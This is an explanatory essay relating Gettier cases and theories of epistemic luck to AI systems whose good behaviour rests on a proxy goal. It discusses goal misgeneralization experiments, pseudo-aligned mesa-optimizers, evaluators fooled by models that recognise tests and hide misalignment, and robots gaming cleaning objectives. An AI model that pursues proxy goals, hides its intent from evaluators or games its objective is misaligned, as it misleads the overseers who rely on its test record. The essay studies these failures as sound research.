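# Gettier Cases, Epistemic Luck and AI Systems That Are Aligned by Luck

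## Lucky true beliefs and proxy goals

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, widely accept that a person can hold a true belief on good evidence and still lack knowledge, because the belief is true only by luck. Such examples are called Gettier cases, after two that the philosopher Edmund Gettier presented in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). AI alignment, the study of whether AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them want, raises a similar question. Is a system aligned if it behaves well only because the goal it acquired in training happens to lead to the right actions? Each topic has its own literature, but few published works treat them together.

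### Knowledge as justified true belief

The knowledge at issue is knowledge that something is the case, such as knowing that a shop is open, as opposed to knowing a person or knowing how to swim. The definition that Gettier attacked sets three conditions, and a person S knows a proposition P exactly when all of them hold:

1. the proposition is true,
2. S believes it, and
3. S has justification for that belief.

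Philosophers abbreviate this to JTB, for "justified true belief". Nobody can know that 84 is prime, because it isn't, and nobody can know something they don't believe. The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses. A man who flips a coin and feels sure, for no reason, that it will land tails may be right, but he doesn't know it. A person's belief is justified, in this sense, if they have adequate support for it, even if they have never argued for it. Most people would struggle to defend the claim that five plus five is ten, but they still know it.

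JTB is often called the "traditional" analysis of knowledge. Jonathan Ichikawa and Matthias Steup, who give these examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), call that label a convenient fiction, because most of the people who spelled out the definition were attacking it. Gettier did, however, cite close variants in the work of Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, and he thought that Plato had perhaps accepted something similar.

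### Gettier's two cases and the stopped clock

Gettier's argument makes two assumptions about justification. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, since good evidence sometimes misleads. The second is that justification carries over in deduction, so if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q for that reason, then S is justified in believing Q too. Denying the first assumption would avoid the problem, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* explains, people would then know next to nothing about the world, because evidence about it almost never rules out every possibility of error.

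In the case of the ten coins, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the president was wrong, and Smith will get the job. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know this. His conclusion is a justified true belief, but it isn't knowledge, because he based it on Jones's coins and it is true because of his own.

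In the other case, Smith believes that Jones owns a Ford, because as far as Smith can remember Jones has always owned one, and he has just offered Smith a ride in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he picks three place names at random and forms three statements. The first is that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Boston, and the other two replace Boston with Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk. An "either-or" statement is true as long as one of its halves is, so each of these follows from the claim about the Ford, and Smith accepts all three on that basis. In fact, Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. The statement about Barcelona is therefore true, but only because of the half for which Smith had no evidence.

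In each story, Smith believes a false claim on good evidence, and the conclusion he draws from it is true only because of an unrelated coincidence. Linda Zagzebski later turned this pattern into a two-step recipe for producing Gettier cases.

Bertrand Russell gave a simpler example before Gettier's paper, in *Human Knowledge* (1948). A person looks at a stopped clock, believing it to be going, at the moment when it happens to be right. The belief about the time is true, and trusting an ordinary clock is reasonable, but the person does not know the time. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a similar case, in which travelers see a mirage, walk toward it, and find real water under a rock at that spot. But Gettier's paper set off the search for a better definition of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, epistemologists now accept almost universally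 that JTB has counterexamples.

### Why banning false premises does not help

Smith reasons from a falsehood in both the coin and Ford cases, so an obvious repair is to add a fourth condition that S must not have inferred the belief from anything false. This stops both cases from counting as knowledge. It arguably excludes the clock case too, if the person looking at the clock relies on the false belief that it is working.

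The condition is too strict as it stands. If Smith is sitting across from Brown in a café in Barcelona, he has two grounds for believing that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. One of them, that Jones owns a Ford, is still false, but Smith clearly knows the statement is true because he can see Brown. A defender can fix this by banning only falsehoods that are essential to the justification.

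Brian Skyrms's 1967 match case also defeats the improved version. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, Pete knows that Sure-Fire matches have always lit when struck, and he knows that the match in his hand is a Sure-Fire. He concludes that it will light. Unknown to him, this is the first defective Sure-Fire ever made, and its impurities raise its ignition temperature above what striking can produce. Just as he strikes it, a burst of "Q-radiation" sets it alight. Pete's belief was true and well supported, and all his evidence was true, but he didn't know that the match would light.

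Pete may have silently assumed that the match was a normal one, and this assumption may have been the false premise. But counting unspoken assumptions makes the condition much harder to apply, because people rely on countless such assumptions and somebody would have to decide which ones are premises. Other cases seem to involve no reasoning at all. Suppose a man in a park looks at a field and believes there is a dog in it. He is looking at a robot that looks exactly like a dog, but a real dog happens to be hidden a few feet away. His belief comes directly from what he sees, so it is hard to find any inference to which the fourth condition could apply.

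### Nearby possibilities

Many philosophers look for the fault common to Gettier cases in what could easily have happened, rather than in false premises. To discuss this precisely, they use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The actual world is one of them. Philosophers can use possible worlds to keep track of what would or could have happened without believing that the others exist somewhere.

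Some possible worlds differ from the actual one more than others. A world in which this morning's bus came a minute later is very near, and one in which gravity works differently is very far away. A nearby possibility is one that could easily have happened. Suppose the person in Russell's example had looked up five minutes later. The stopped clock would have shown the same time, and the belief would have been false. With a working clock, the person would have formed a different belief, also true. Similarly, if the burst of radiation had come a moment later, Pete would have been holding an unlit match.

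Several definitions of epistemic luck use possible worlds, but they differ on how many of those worlds the belief must be false in. Mark Heller counts a true belief as lucky if it is false in at least one world from a set determined by context. Duncan Pritchard's 2005 definition requires the belief to be false in most of the nearby worlds where the person forms it in the same way. A belief that is false in only a few nearby worlds can therefore be lucky for Heller but not for Pritchard. Nearness is also vague and has no agreed measure, which is a problem for modal safety, the condition that a success could not easily have been a failure. Other philosophers define luck as a lack of control instead.

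### What training leaves open

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behavior down rule by rule. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a gap in this process in general terms. The developers start with a large family of functions that turn inputs into outputs. In a neural network, a list of numbers θ (the parameters) picks out one function f_θ from the family. A score s(f_θ, D_train) measures how well that function does on the training data, and training searches for parameters that give a high score.

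Suppose two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well on D_train but produce functions that behave differently on some later data, D_test. The score gives no reason to prefer either setting. Which one the developers get depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training. The danger grows when the later data come from different circumstances than the training data, which is called distribution shift.

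An AI system can likewise behave as intended while pursuing a different goal. The intended goal is what the people responsible for the system want it to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that leads to the same behavior in the situations the system has met so far. Suppose a clinic wants its booking assistant to give the earliest appointments to the most urgent patients. In the clinic's old records, doctors happened to write longer referral letters for more urgent patients. An assistant that sorts patients by urgency and one that sorts them by letter length would make the same bookings on those records and earn the same score.

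When a system trained in this way meets new situations and competently pursues the wrong goal, researchers speak of goal misgeneralization. Earlier work by Di Langosco and colleagues had defined it for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, as goal-directed behavior that fails to earn a high reward. Shah and colleagues widened the definition to any kind of learning and added a test of ability. In their version a model misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new setting,

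- it has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal,
- its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

"Consistent" means only that the model performs the task well without further tuning. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. It also does not require a mistake in the reward, which separates goal misgeneralization from specification gaming, where the developers reward the wrong thing and the model does it.

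Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit colored spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it, usually getting the order right on the first try. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent could observe its own penalties, so it could have stopped following and started to explore, but it kept following the anti-expert and accumulating penalties.

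They also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of ability was fairly harmless, because an agent that wanders at random or does nothing usually ends up with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent that skillfully followed the anti-expert finished far below zero.

A second experiment suggests that this kind of failure can happen even when the training data contains signs of the difference between the two goals. An agent on a grid was rewarded for collecting apples and penalized when monsters attacked it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but protected it. Shah and colleagues trained one version on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, shields were useless, but the agent kept collecting them and so collected fewer apples, though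 it did not ignore apples altogether. In training it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, but going for shields worked well enough that training did not correct it. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

Language models can do the same without any change to their parameters. A prompt for Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to request from the user. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" This behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

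### Alignment as behavior and alignment as motive

Whether the sphere-visiting agent was aligned while it still had the expert to follow depends on what "aligned" means, and researchers disagree about that. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that are called AI alignment, and argue that they differ even about what is supposed to be aligned. Under Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if its measurable behavior is what its developers want. Social Judiciousness concerns how a system's outputs affect society once people are using it. Takeover Avoidance, which grew out of worries about future systems more capable than humans, concerns what a system optimizes for, and counts it as misaligned if it aims at undesirable effects in the world. For research on present systems, they suggest a stand-in called Preference Alignment, which requires a system to have "preference-like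 states" and its preferences to be desirable by some standard.

The distinction in this scheme that matters most for luck is between behavioral definitions of alignment, which concern what a system does, and motivational definitions, which concern what it is aiming at. These labels are not Jha and colleagues' own, but Task Reliability is behavioral in this sense, while Takeover Avoidance and Preference Alignment are motivational. Social Judiciousness concerns outputs and their consequences, so it is closer to behavioral. The choice of definition has practical effects. For example, Jha and colleagues point to training that makes a model's written reasoning look inoffensive. This is an improvement by a behavioral measure, but it may leave the undesirable behavior intact and teach the model to hide its intent.

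The sphere agent counts as aligned under a behavioral definition that covers only the training situations. Applying a motivational definition requires knowing which goal the agent had. The framework of Shah and colleagues can't settle this while the expert is present, because everything the agent does fits both following the bot and visiting the spheres correctly. The two goals lead to different behavior only after the swap. But the swap changed the agent's partner, not its training, so it is reasonable to infer that the agent already tended to follow whatever bot was there.

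Someone who prefers behavioral definitions can accept that inference and widen the definition to cover what a system would do in other situations. The agent then fails on either kind of definition. How much disagreement would remain is unclear, partly because Jha and colleagues leave open what it takes for an AI system to have preference-like states at all.

Evaluators see only a sample of a system's possible behavior, mostly from tests, and current models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), setting out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, call for evaluations that still work when a model recognizes the test and may hide its misalignment. An evaluator can therefore judge a system aligned based on behavior that both a well-motivated system and a badly motivated one would have shown.

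## How a Gettier case maps onto an AI system

A booking assistant that finds urgent patients by looking for long letters is much like a person who reads the right time off a stopped clock. In both cases the result is right and there was good reason to expect it to be right, but it depends on a coincidence. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) is one of the few works to apply Gettier's problem to AI systems. It deals with software that lets AI models act as agents and use tools. Such software often fails to separate what a system has observed from what a model has generated, so a statement can be treated as knowledge although nothing connects its justification to the fact that makes it true.

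That comparison concerns statements. Applying it to goals is a further step, and it is easier to judge with definite numbers.

### The clinic example

In this invented example, half of a clinic's patients are urgent and belong on a fast list, but the assistant picks those with long referral letters. Letter length matches urgency in 990 of every 1,000 referrals at this clinic, so the assistant places 990 patients correctly. Other clinics require doctors to fill in a form of fixed length, and there length matches urgency in only 500 of every 1,000 referrals, which is no better than tossing a coin.

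The clinic's old records may contain no trace of the problem. If each referral is an independent draw, a batch of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no disagreement, in which case sorting by letter length would earn a perfect score. A batch of 1,000 would almost certainly contain a few errors, but evaluators could easily attribute a 1% error rate to ordinary mistakes.

The parts of a Gettier case have these counterparts, where a policy is a rule that takes a system from situations to actions:

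| Gettier case | AI system | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The belief | The goal or policy | Put patients with long letters on the fast list |
| Its truth | Good behavior | Urgent patients get onto the fast list |
| Its justification | The training and test record | A perfect score on the old records |
| The coincidence that makes it true | The overlap between the proxy goal and the intended goal | Doctors here write longer letters about urgent patients |

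Good behavior that depends on such an overlap is lucky alignment. The assistant's 990 correct placements depend on a writing habit among the local doctors, and a new form would end that habit.

### Where the fit is loose

The biggest difference is that goals are not true or false. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains, a belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list and a detective who writes down what he buys. If the list and the shopping don't match, the detective should correct his list, but the shopper should change what he buys. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell this story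 while arguing against defining belief and desire by their direction of fit. The mapping doesn't need such a definition, but it does need something to stand in for truth.

The counterpart of truth has to be agreement between the system's behavior and the intended goal. The system's own goal can't be the standard, because on the ten referrals in every 1,000 where letters and urgency disagree, the assistant does exactly what its goal requires and puts the patient in the wrong place. People set the intended goal, whereas the truth of a belief about the time depends on what time it is, not on what anybody wants.

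The LessWrong post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* and its comments show how this can cause confusion. The post objects to the word "misgeneralization" because it suggests that a system had the right concept and extended it badly. Primates who invent condoms are not misapplying a concept of genetic fitness, since they were never pursuing fitness. One commenter replied that the "mis" refers to the programmer's standard, as a programmer might say her software did the wrong thing. The mapping needs only the commenter's reading, because behavior can be good by luck, judged by what the people responsible want, even if the goal behind it is not a mistake by the system's own standards.

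The same post describes an AI that seems to want to make people happy but has neither that goal nor a single proxy for it. Several other goals, such as desires for energy and memory, happen to balance in a way that makes it please people during training. Becoming more capable later upsets this balance. Since no single goal corresponds to the belief in a Gettier case, the comparison has to use the AI's whole policy. Some commenters doubted that this differs in kind from having one wrong goal.

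A policy also differs from a belief because it is used repeatedly. Russell's clock-watcher has one belief about the time, which is either true or false. The assistant's policy gives the right result for 990 patients and the wrong one for ten. An evaluator can therefore ask whether luck explains a single placement or the policy's whole record, and the answers may differ.

The AI counterpart of justification depends on which theory of justification one accepts. Internalists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that justification depends only on states internal to the believer, such as the person's evidence. The clock-watcher has reasons for trusting the clock, but nothing suggests that the assistant has reasons for its goal. Its developers are the ones who have its record, so on an internalist view the record supports their trust in the assistant, and any luck may lie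 in the evaluator's judgment. Externalists allow factors outside the believer to count. One externalist view, process reliabilism, treats a belief as justified if the process that formed it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Similarly, a training method could usually produce well-behaved systems even if none of them had evidence for anything, so the externalist reading carries over to AI more easily.

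### Bad luck cancelled by good luck

The table contains one coincidence, but many philosophers think a Gettier case needs two pieces of luck. Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, gives a recipe for constructing such cases:

1. Start with a belief that has enough justification for knowledge but is false because of bad luck.
2. Add a piece of good luck that makes the belief true after all, and that is independent of the justification.

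In one of Zagzebski's examples, Mary looks into her dimly lit living room and sees a man she takes to be her husband in his usual chair. Her eyesight is good, and she has correctly recognized him this way many times. But the man is her husband's brother, who looks a lot like him and who she has strong reason to believe is in Australia. Her belief that her husband is in the living room is justified but false. Zagzebski then adds that the husband is sitting on the other side of the room, where Mary can't see him. Her belief is now true, and her grounds for it are as good as before, but she still doesn't know that her husband is in the room.

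The case of the ten coins has the same two parts. In *The Gettier Problem*, Church describes Smith as a victim of "double luck". Smith had the bad luck to be misled by strong evidence about Jones, and the good luck to have ten coins himself. In *Bad Luck for the Anti-Luck Epistemologist*, Borges (2016) calls Zagzebski's formula the standard understanding of how luck enters Gettier cases, but points out that Smith's conclusion is never false. The two steps are therefore easiest to read as stages in composing a story, not as events within it.

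### Proxy alignment and suboptimality alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of misaligned system that can be checked against this recipe. It considers the possibility that training might produce a system that itself searches for high-scoring options. It distinguishes the base objective, which training uses to select the system, from the mesa-objective, which the system uses to select its actions. A system is pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn to navigate mazes in which every door is red. A reward of 1 for reaching a door is then equivalent to a reward of 1 for reaching something red, and the difference appears only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

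The base objective is not the same as the intended goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) stresses that the objective developers specify is usually only a stand-in for what they want, and that trained models do not perfectly satisfy even the specified objective. A lucky overlap could therefore occur between the intended goal and the specified objective, or between the specified objective and the model's behavior. The clinic example sets aside the first possibility by assuming that the training score rewards exactly what the clinic wants.

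In proxy alignment, the system pursues something that correlates with the base objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible. Sweeping makes floors clean, so the robot scores well, but given the chance it will scatter the dust again so that it has more to sweep. Another robot's objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it finds that the soil in a potted plant is an easier source than the floor.

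Zagzebski's recipe doesn't fit the clinic's assistant, which is a case of proxy alignment. The assistant has the wrong goal, but at this clinic pursuing that goal leads it to recommend the right placements, without anything else having to correct its behavior. The assistant learned to use letters because they track urgency, so even if one calls the wrong goal bad luck and the link between letters and urgency good luck, the two are not independent.

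The Gettier comparison fits suboptimality alignment better, where a wrong objective and some further defect together produce good behavior. Hubinger and colleagues' example is a cleaning robot that wants to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. Cleaning a room only moves the dirt elsewhere, which doesn't serve that objective, but the robot cleans because it falsely believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. If it later learns that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning.

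Suppose another clinic assistant aims to fill the fast list with the least urgent patients. The clinic grades urgency from 1, the most urgent, to 5, but the assistant reads the scale upside down and puts the urgent patients on the fast list. If an engineer fixes the misreading, the assistant will start making those patients wait. Here an improvement to the system itself exposes the problem, whereas in proxy alignment a change in the surroundings does. The defect can also be a mere limitation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest, as a perhaps more realistic case, a system that at first knows only a simple, harmless way to achieve its objective and behaves well until it has run long enough to think of a complicated, harmful one.

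Even this is not quite a Gettier case, because the good luck is not independent of the system's training record. Hubinger and colleagues specify that training has selected the system to make mistakes that lead to good outcomes. A robot that wanted less stuff to exist and understood that cleaning doesn't destroy dirt would have scored badly, and training would have changed it. Similarly, a teacher who marks only final answers will pass some pupils whose two arithmetic errors cancel out. Their answers are lucky given their methods, but it is no surprise that such pupils are among those who passed.

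For full independence, training must have had nothing to do with the cancelling factor. Suppose the original assistant moves to a clinic with fixed-length forms, where it should do no better than a coin toss. The scanner there happens to attach test results to the files of urgent patients, and the assistant counts the extra pages as part of the letter. The move would have made the assistant's excellent record worthless, but an unrelated fact about the scanner restores its success. This case follows the recipe exactly, starting from a system that is merely proxy-aligned.

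Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative, and their robots are thought experiments. These examples show that errors can cancel in principle, but not how often this happens in trained systems.

### What a fallible test leaves open

Zagzebski's recipe is also the core of an argument that Gettier cases are inescapable. Suppose someone proposes that knowledge is true belief plus some condition X, where X is closely connected with truth, such as good evidence or a reliable process. If X does not guarantee truth, a belief can meet X and still be false. The belief must be false by luck, because if it were false due to some feature that could be described in general terms, the proposer could revise X to exclude that feature. If we change the case so that an independent piece of luck makes the belief true, we have a true belief that meets X but isn't knowledge.

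Strengthening the condition that knowledge adds to true belief does not prevent Gettier cases unless that condition rules out error completely. In Zagzebski's example, Dr. Jones has very good evidence that her patient has virus X. The symptoms fit no other known virus, the antibody level is extremely high, all her evidence is true, and she would have made the same diagnosis in a wide range of other circumstances. But her diagnosis is false, because an unknown virus is causing the symptoms and the antibodies remain from an old infection due to a quirk in the patient's biochemistry. Zagzebski then supposes that the patient has just caught virus X, too recently for it to affect the symptoms or the blood test, which makes the diagnosis true.

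She sees three ways to respond:

- Define justification so that no false belief can have it. Truth then becomes a superfluous condition, and few philosophers have accepted this.
- Loosen the connection between justification and truth so much that knowledge is mostly luck anyway, and count Gettier cases as knowledge.
- Keep a fallible condition X and add a separate clause about luck.

The first response, like denying that a justified belief can be false, implies that people know almost nothing. Church adds that a weaker guarantee would not be enough. Ruling out error in all nearby possible worlds is already a strong demand, but a remote possibility might still turn out to be actual.

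The argument carries over to alignment tests, though Zagzebski writes only about knowledge. If a system could pass a test and still behave badly in use, we can imagine adding some feature of its surroundings, unrelated to the test, that makes its behavior good. The system then passes and behaves well, but only by luck. The same construction works for a thousand tests, as long as some badly behaved system could pass them all.

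Real tests are fallible in this sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) concludes more generally that no finite amount of feedback can guarantee that a system has learned the intended objective, or that its good behavior will continue in new conditions.

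Testing is still useful. The argument shows that lucky passes are possible, but it doesn't show how common they are. Evaluators who tried the clinic's assistant on 100 referrals with fixed-length forms would see it get about 50 wrong, and would stop trusting it. But a test can expose a coincidence only if somebody thinks to vary what the coincidence depends on, so a perfect record on familiar cases is weak evidence about the goal behind it.

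Some tests do guarantee success. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs and a valid proof is all anyone wanted. A system that passes this check has succeeded at the task, whatever it is aiming at. Such guarantees are hard to extend to behavior in general. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) assumes somebody has already turned the intended goal into a function that labels each output acceptable or not. Even then, no general procedure can decide for every possible AI system whether its outputs will always be acceptable. The paper recommends building systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to align arbitrary ones afterwards. For such a guarantee, the clinic would first need to define urgency exactly, which it currently leaves to a doctor's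 judgment.

### Lucky success in language models

Researchers have measured lucky success directly, but more in answers and explanations than in goals. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports experiments on language models that could look up missing information but sometimes answered without doing so. Each question came in two versions that looked identical to the model, but the hidden information made the same answer right in one version and wrong in the other. In 21 of the 64 cases that called for a lookup, the model presented an unsupported answer as established. Eleven of those answers were right and ten were wrong. This nearly even split reflects the paired design, so it doesn't indicate how often guesses succeed in ordinary use.

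An automatic checker then looked for answers that lacked support, without information about which were correct, and requested the missing evidence. All ten wrong answers became right, and the eleven lucky ones stayed the same but gained support. This worked because the visible evidence showed whether an answer had support. Repairing lucky alignment in the same way would require knowing whether a system's behavior came from the intended goal, which behavior alone does not show.

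Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the concept of epistemic luck to language models that act successfully on wrong explanations. The study mainly tested Claude Opus 4.5 and used GPT-5.2 as a check. In each round, the model received measurements from a system, stated a hypothesis about what was limiting the system, chose a change, and saw the outcome. Chacón Sartori recorded how often the change improved the outcome and how often the measurements moved as the hypothesis predicted.

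One task was to make programs run faster using twelve possible instructions to the compiler, the software that translates code for the machine. The measurements gave only indirect signs of what was happening inside the processor. The other task was to choose training settings for a small image classifier from 24 possible changes. In that task, the model had direct measurements of the relevant quantities, such as the classifier's error.

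| Task | Changes that helped | Explanations that matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% | +31 points |
| Choosing training settings | 60% | 90% | −30 points |

The study's main result is the difference between the two gaps, which is 61 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 33.1 to 91.3. The row about speeding up programs matters more for the question of luck. If both percentages cover the same rounds, the change helped in at least 31% of them even though the explanation did not match. For the training settings, that figure can be at most 10%. In one case, the model recommended a change that was supposed to speed up a program by reducing failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, but the rate of failed lookups stayed at about 22.2%. Chacón Sartori compares such successes to Gettier cases because the result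 was right, but not for the reason given.

The evidence for the swing is limited. There were only two tasks, and they differed in how much the model could observe, the number of options, and how much established advice the training data probably contained, so Chacón Sartori does not claim that observability caused the reversal. Matching a measurement is also an imperfect test of an explanation, because the measurement can change for other reasons or miss a real effect. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the individual explanation rates at 10 to 15 points. An appendix on how much history the model received reports average action success of 33.3% at best, far below the 72% and 60% in the main results.

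The results are even weaker evidence about lucky alignment. The researcher gave the model a task, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was pursuing a different one. Its explanation of how its action would help was wrong, but that explanation may have played no part in the choice. Chacón Sartori proposes that the model had absorbed sound rules of thumb from its training data, which would make its successes more like those of a mechanic who fixes engines well but explains them badly. To find lucky alignment, an experiment would have to take two goals that lead to the same action, change the situation so that they lead to different actions, and see which goal the system follows, as Shah and colleagues did when they replaced the expert bot.

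## Which kinds of luck count against alignment

Every trained system depends partly on luck. Its training could have started from different random numbers, and its developers could have had different records. If any luck at all ruled out alignment, no trained system would be aligned.

Epistemologists face the same difficulty with knowledge. The sole survivor of a plane crash is lucky to be alive, but she knows that she survived. A man who barely survives being shot is lucky that he can still think, but he can know that somebody shot him. Peter Unger pointed out harmless cases like these in 1968, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Distinguishing harmless luck from luck that prevents knowledge requires some account of what luck is.

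### Three accounts of luck

On the simplest account, a lucky event is an improbable one that matters to somebody. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Luck* gives Nicholas Rescher's formula for it:

Luck = S × (1 − Prob[E])

Here S is how much the event E matters to the person, and Prob[E] is the probability of E. Winning a million dollars at roulette is therefore luckier than winning one dollar at the same odds.

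Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, objects that two events can be equally probable without being equally lucky. He compares a lottery ticket with a bet that he will win the 100 meters at the next Olympics, supposing that both are about equally likely to win. Someone who loses the lottery has had bad luck, because she would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, but someone who loses the bet hasn't, because a great deal would have to change before Pritchard won a sprint. E. J. Coffman, however, thinks that losing a lottery is merely unfortunate rather than bad luck, since it was so likely.

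Pritchard's own account of luck is modal. It applies the same test to events in general that he uses for beliefs, by considering nearby possible worlds. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. The nearer those worlds are, the luckier the event. For example, a person is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses by inches than if it misses by a yard.

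Philosophers dispute how wide the class must be. Pritchard originally meant something approaching half of the nearby worlds, and Coffman suggested at least half. Neil Levy lets the share depend on the stakes. Someone who survives a one-in-six chance of dying at Russian roulette seems clearly lucky, but someone who wins a dollar at poker with a one-in-six chance of losing does not. Coffman replies that, by this reasoning, we are lucky to survive every flight we take.

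A third account defines luck as a lack of control. This explains lottery wins well, but nobody controls the sunrise, and it isn't lucky that the sun comes up. Wayne Riggs therefore adds that an event is lucky for someone only if she also failed to exploit it. In his example, two prisoners are about to be executed by captors who would take a solar eclipse as an order from the gods to stop. Only one prisoner knows that an eclipse is due at that hour. When the captors release them both, only the prisoner who didn't know is lucky. Coffman responds with the case of a woman who doesn't know that her underground shelter runs on solar power. She neither controls nor exploits the sunrise, but he thinks she isn't lucky each morning that the sun rises. *Thinking about luck* (Coffman 2007) considers combined analyses, and the version that the encyclopedia attributes to him requires both a lack of control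 and that the event fails to occur in at least half of the nearby worlds.

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, but their accounts disagree about the clinic's booking assistant, which sorts patients by the length of their referral letters. Each placement has a 99% chance of being right, so on the probability account a correct one is hardly lucky. On the modal account, whether it is lucky depends on how close the clinic is to adopting the fixed-length form. The assistant's success is fragile, and therefore lucky, if the partners rejected the form last week by one vote, but not if the doctors' writing habits are firmly settled.

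On Riggs's account, whether the developers were lucky depends on what they knew. Developers who had never noticed the link between length and urgency neither controlled nor exploited it, so they were lucky. But if they had studied the doctors' habits and chosen letter length as an easily measured sign of urgency, they would be like the prisoner who expected the eclipse. The placements would be the same in both cases, so an evaluator who calls them lucky has to specify who was lucky.

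McKinnon applies a version of the probability account to records instead of single events. On this version, a series of results is lucky to the extent that it departs from the expected rate. A basketball player who normally makes 90% of her free throws is lucky if she makes 97 out of 100, though nobody can tell which of the shots were the lucky ones. The account leaves open which expected rate to use. If it is the rate for this clinic, 990 correct placements in 1,000 involve no luck. If it is the rate at clinics with the fixed form, 500 in 1,000, nearly half of the 990 successes are luck.

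### The buried treasure

Jennifer Lackey's best-known counterexample to the modal account is a lucky event that could not easily have failed to happen. Carter and Peterson quote it in full in *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*. Sophie, who is dying, wants to bury her treasure in the northwest corner of her island, in soil where roses will grow. Only one patch of land qualifies, and she knows enough about soil to find it at once. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing of this, comes to the same corner to plant a rose bush. He is also an expert on soil, so he digs in the same patch and finds the treasure.

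Vincent's discovery of the treasure seems extremely lucky, but the modal account implies that it wasn't. He and the person who buried it both had firm reasons for choosing that spot, so he finds the treasure in nearly all nearby worlds.

Pritchard replies that once the details make the discovery truly inevitable, we should call it fortunate, not lucky. Levy, in *What, and where, luck is*, also calls the discovery only fortunate, but he finds luck earlier in the story, before Vincent digs. Porter (2022), in *Fortune*, also separates the two concepts and argues that anyone who holds a modal or probability account of luck should do so. But English speakers use "lucky" and "fortunate" almost interchangeably, so Pritchard's reply implies that they often use the words wrongly. Stoutenburg, in *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck*, rejects Levy's argument and ties luck to a person's evidence instead.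 On that account, the discovery was lucky because Vincent had no reason to expect a treasure, even though he was bound to find it.

Carter and Peterson try to save the modal account by counting distant worlds as well as near ones. For each distance *x* from the actual world, they take the share of worlds in which the event does not happen, 1 − *d*(*E*, *x*), and multiply it by a weight *w*(*x*) that shrinks as the distance grows. The sum over all distances measures how lucky the event is. Vincent finds nothing in a great many of the more distant worlds, so his discovery can come out as lucky. Whether it does depends on the weights and on a threshold, and Carter and Peterson specify neither. *An account of luck, fortune, and fate* (2026) calls existing accounts of luck deeply flawed and builds a new one on the difference between events that depend on skill and events that don't.

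An AI system could be in Vincent's position. Suppose the clinic's assistant moves to a second clinic, where an insurer has long required extra pages for every urgent referral. The assistant's rule and the insurer's requirement are both fixed, and they are unrelated. The assistant will keep placing patients correctly, and on the modal account this is not luck. Its alignment is still lucky, because the insurer's requirement suits its rule only by coincidence.

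The modal account is therefore better at identifying fragile good behavior than coincidental good behavior. Someone deciding whether to use the assistant next month may care mainly about fragility, but anyone who wants to know what the assistant is aiming at will care about the coincidence, even if it lasts for decades.

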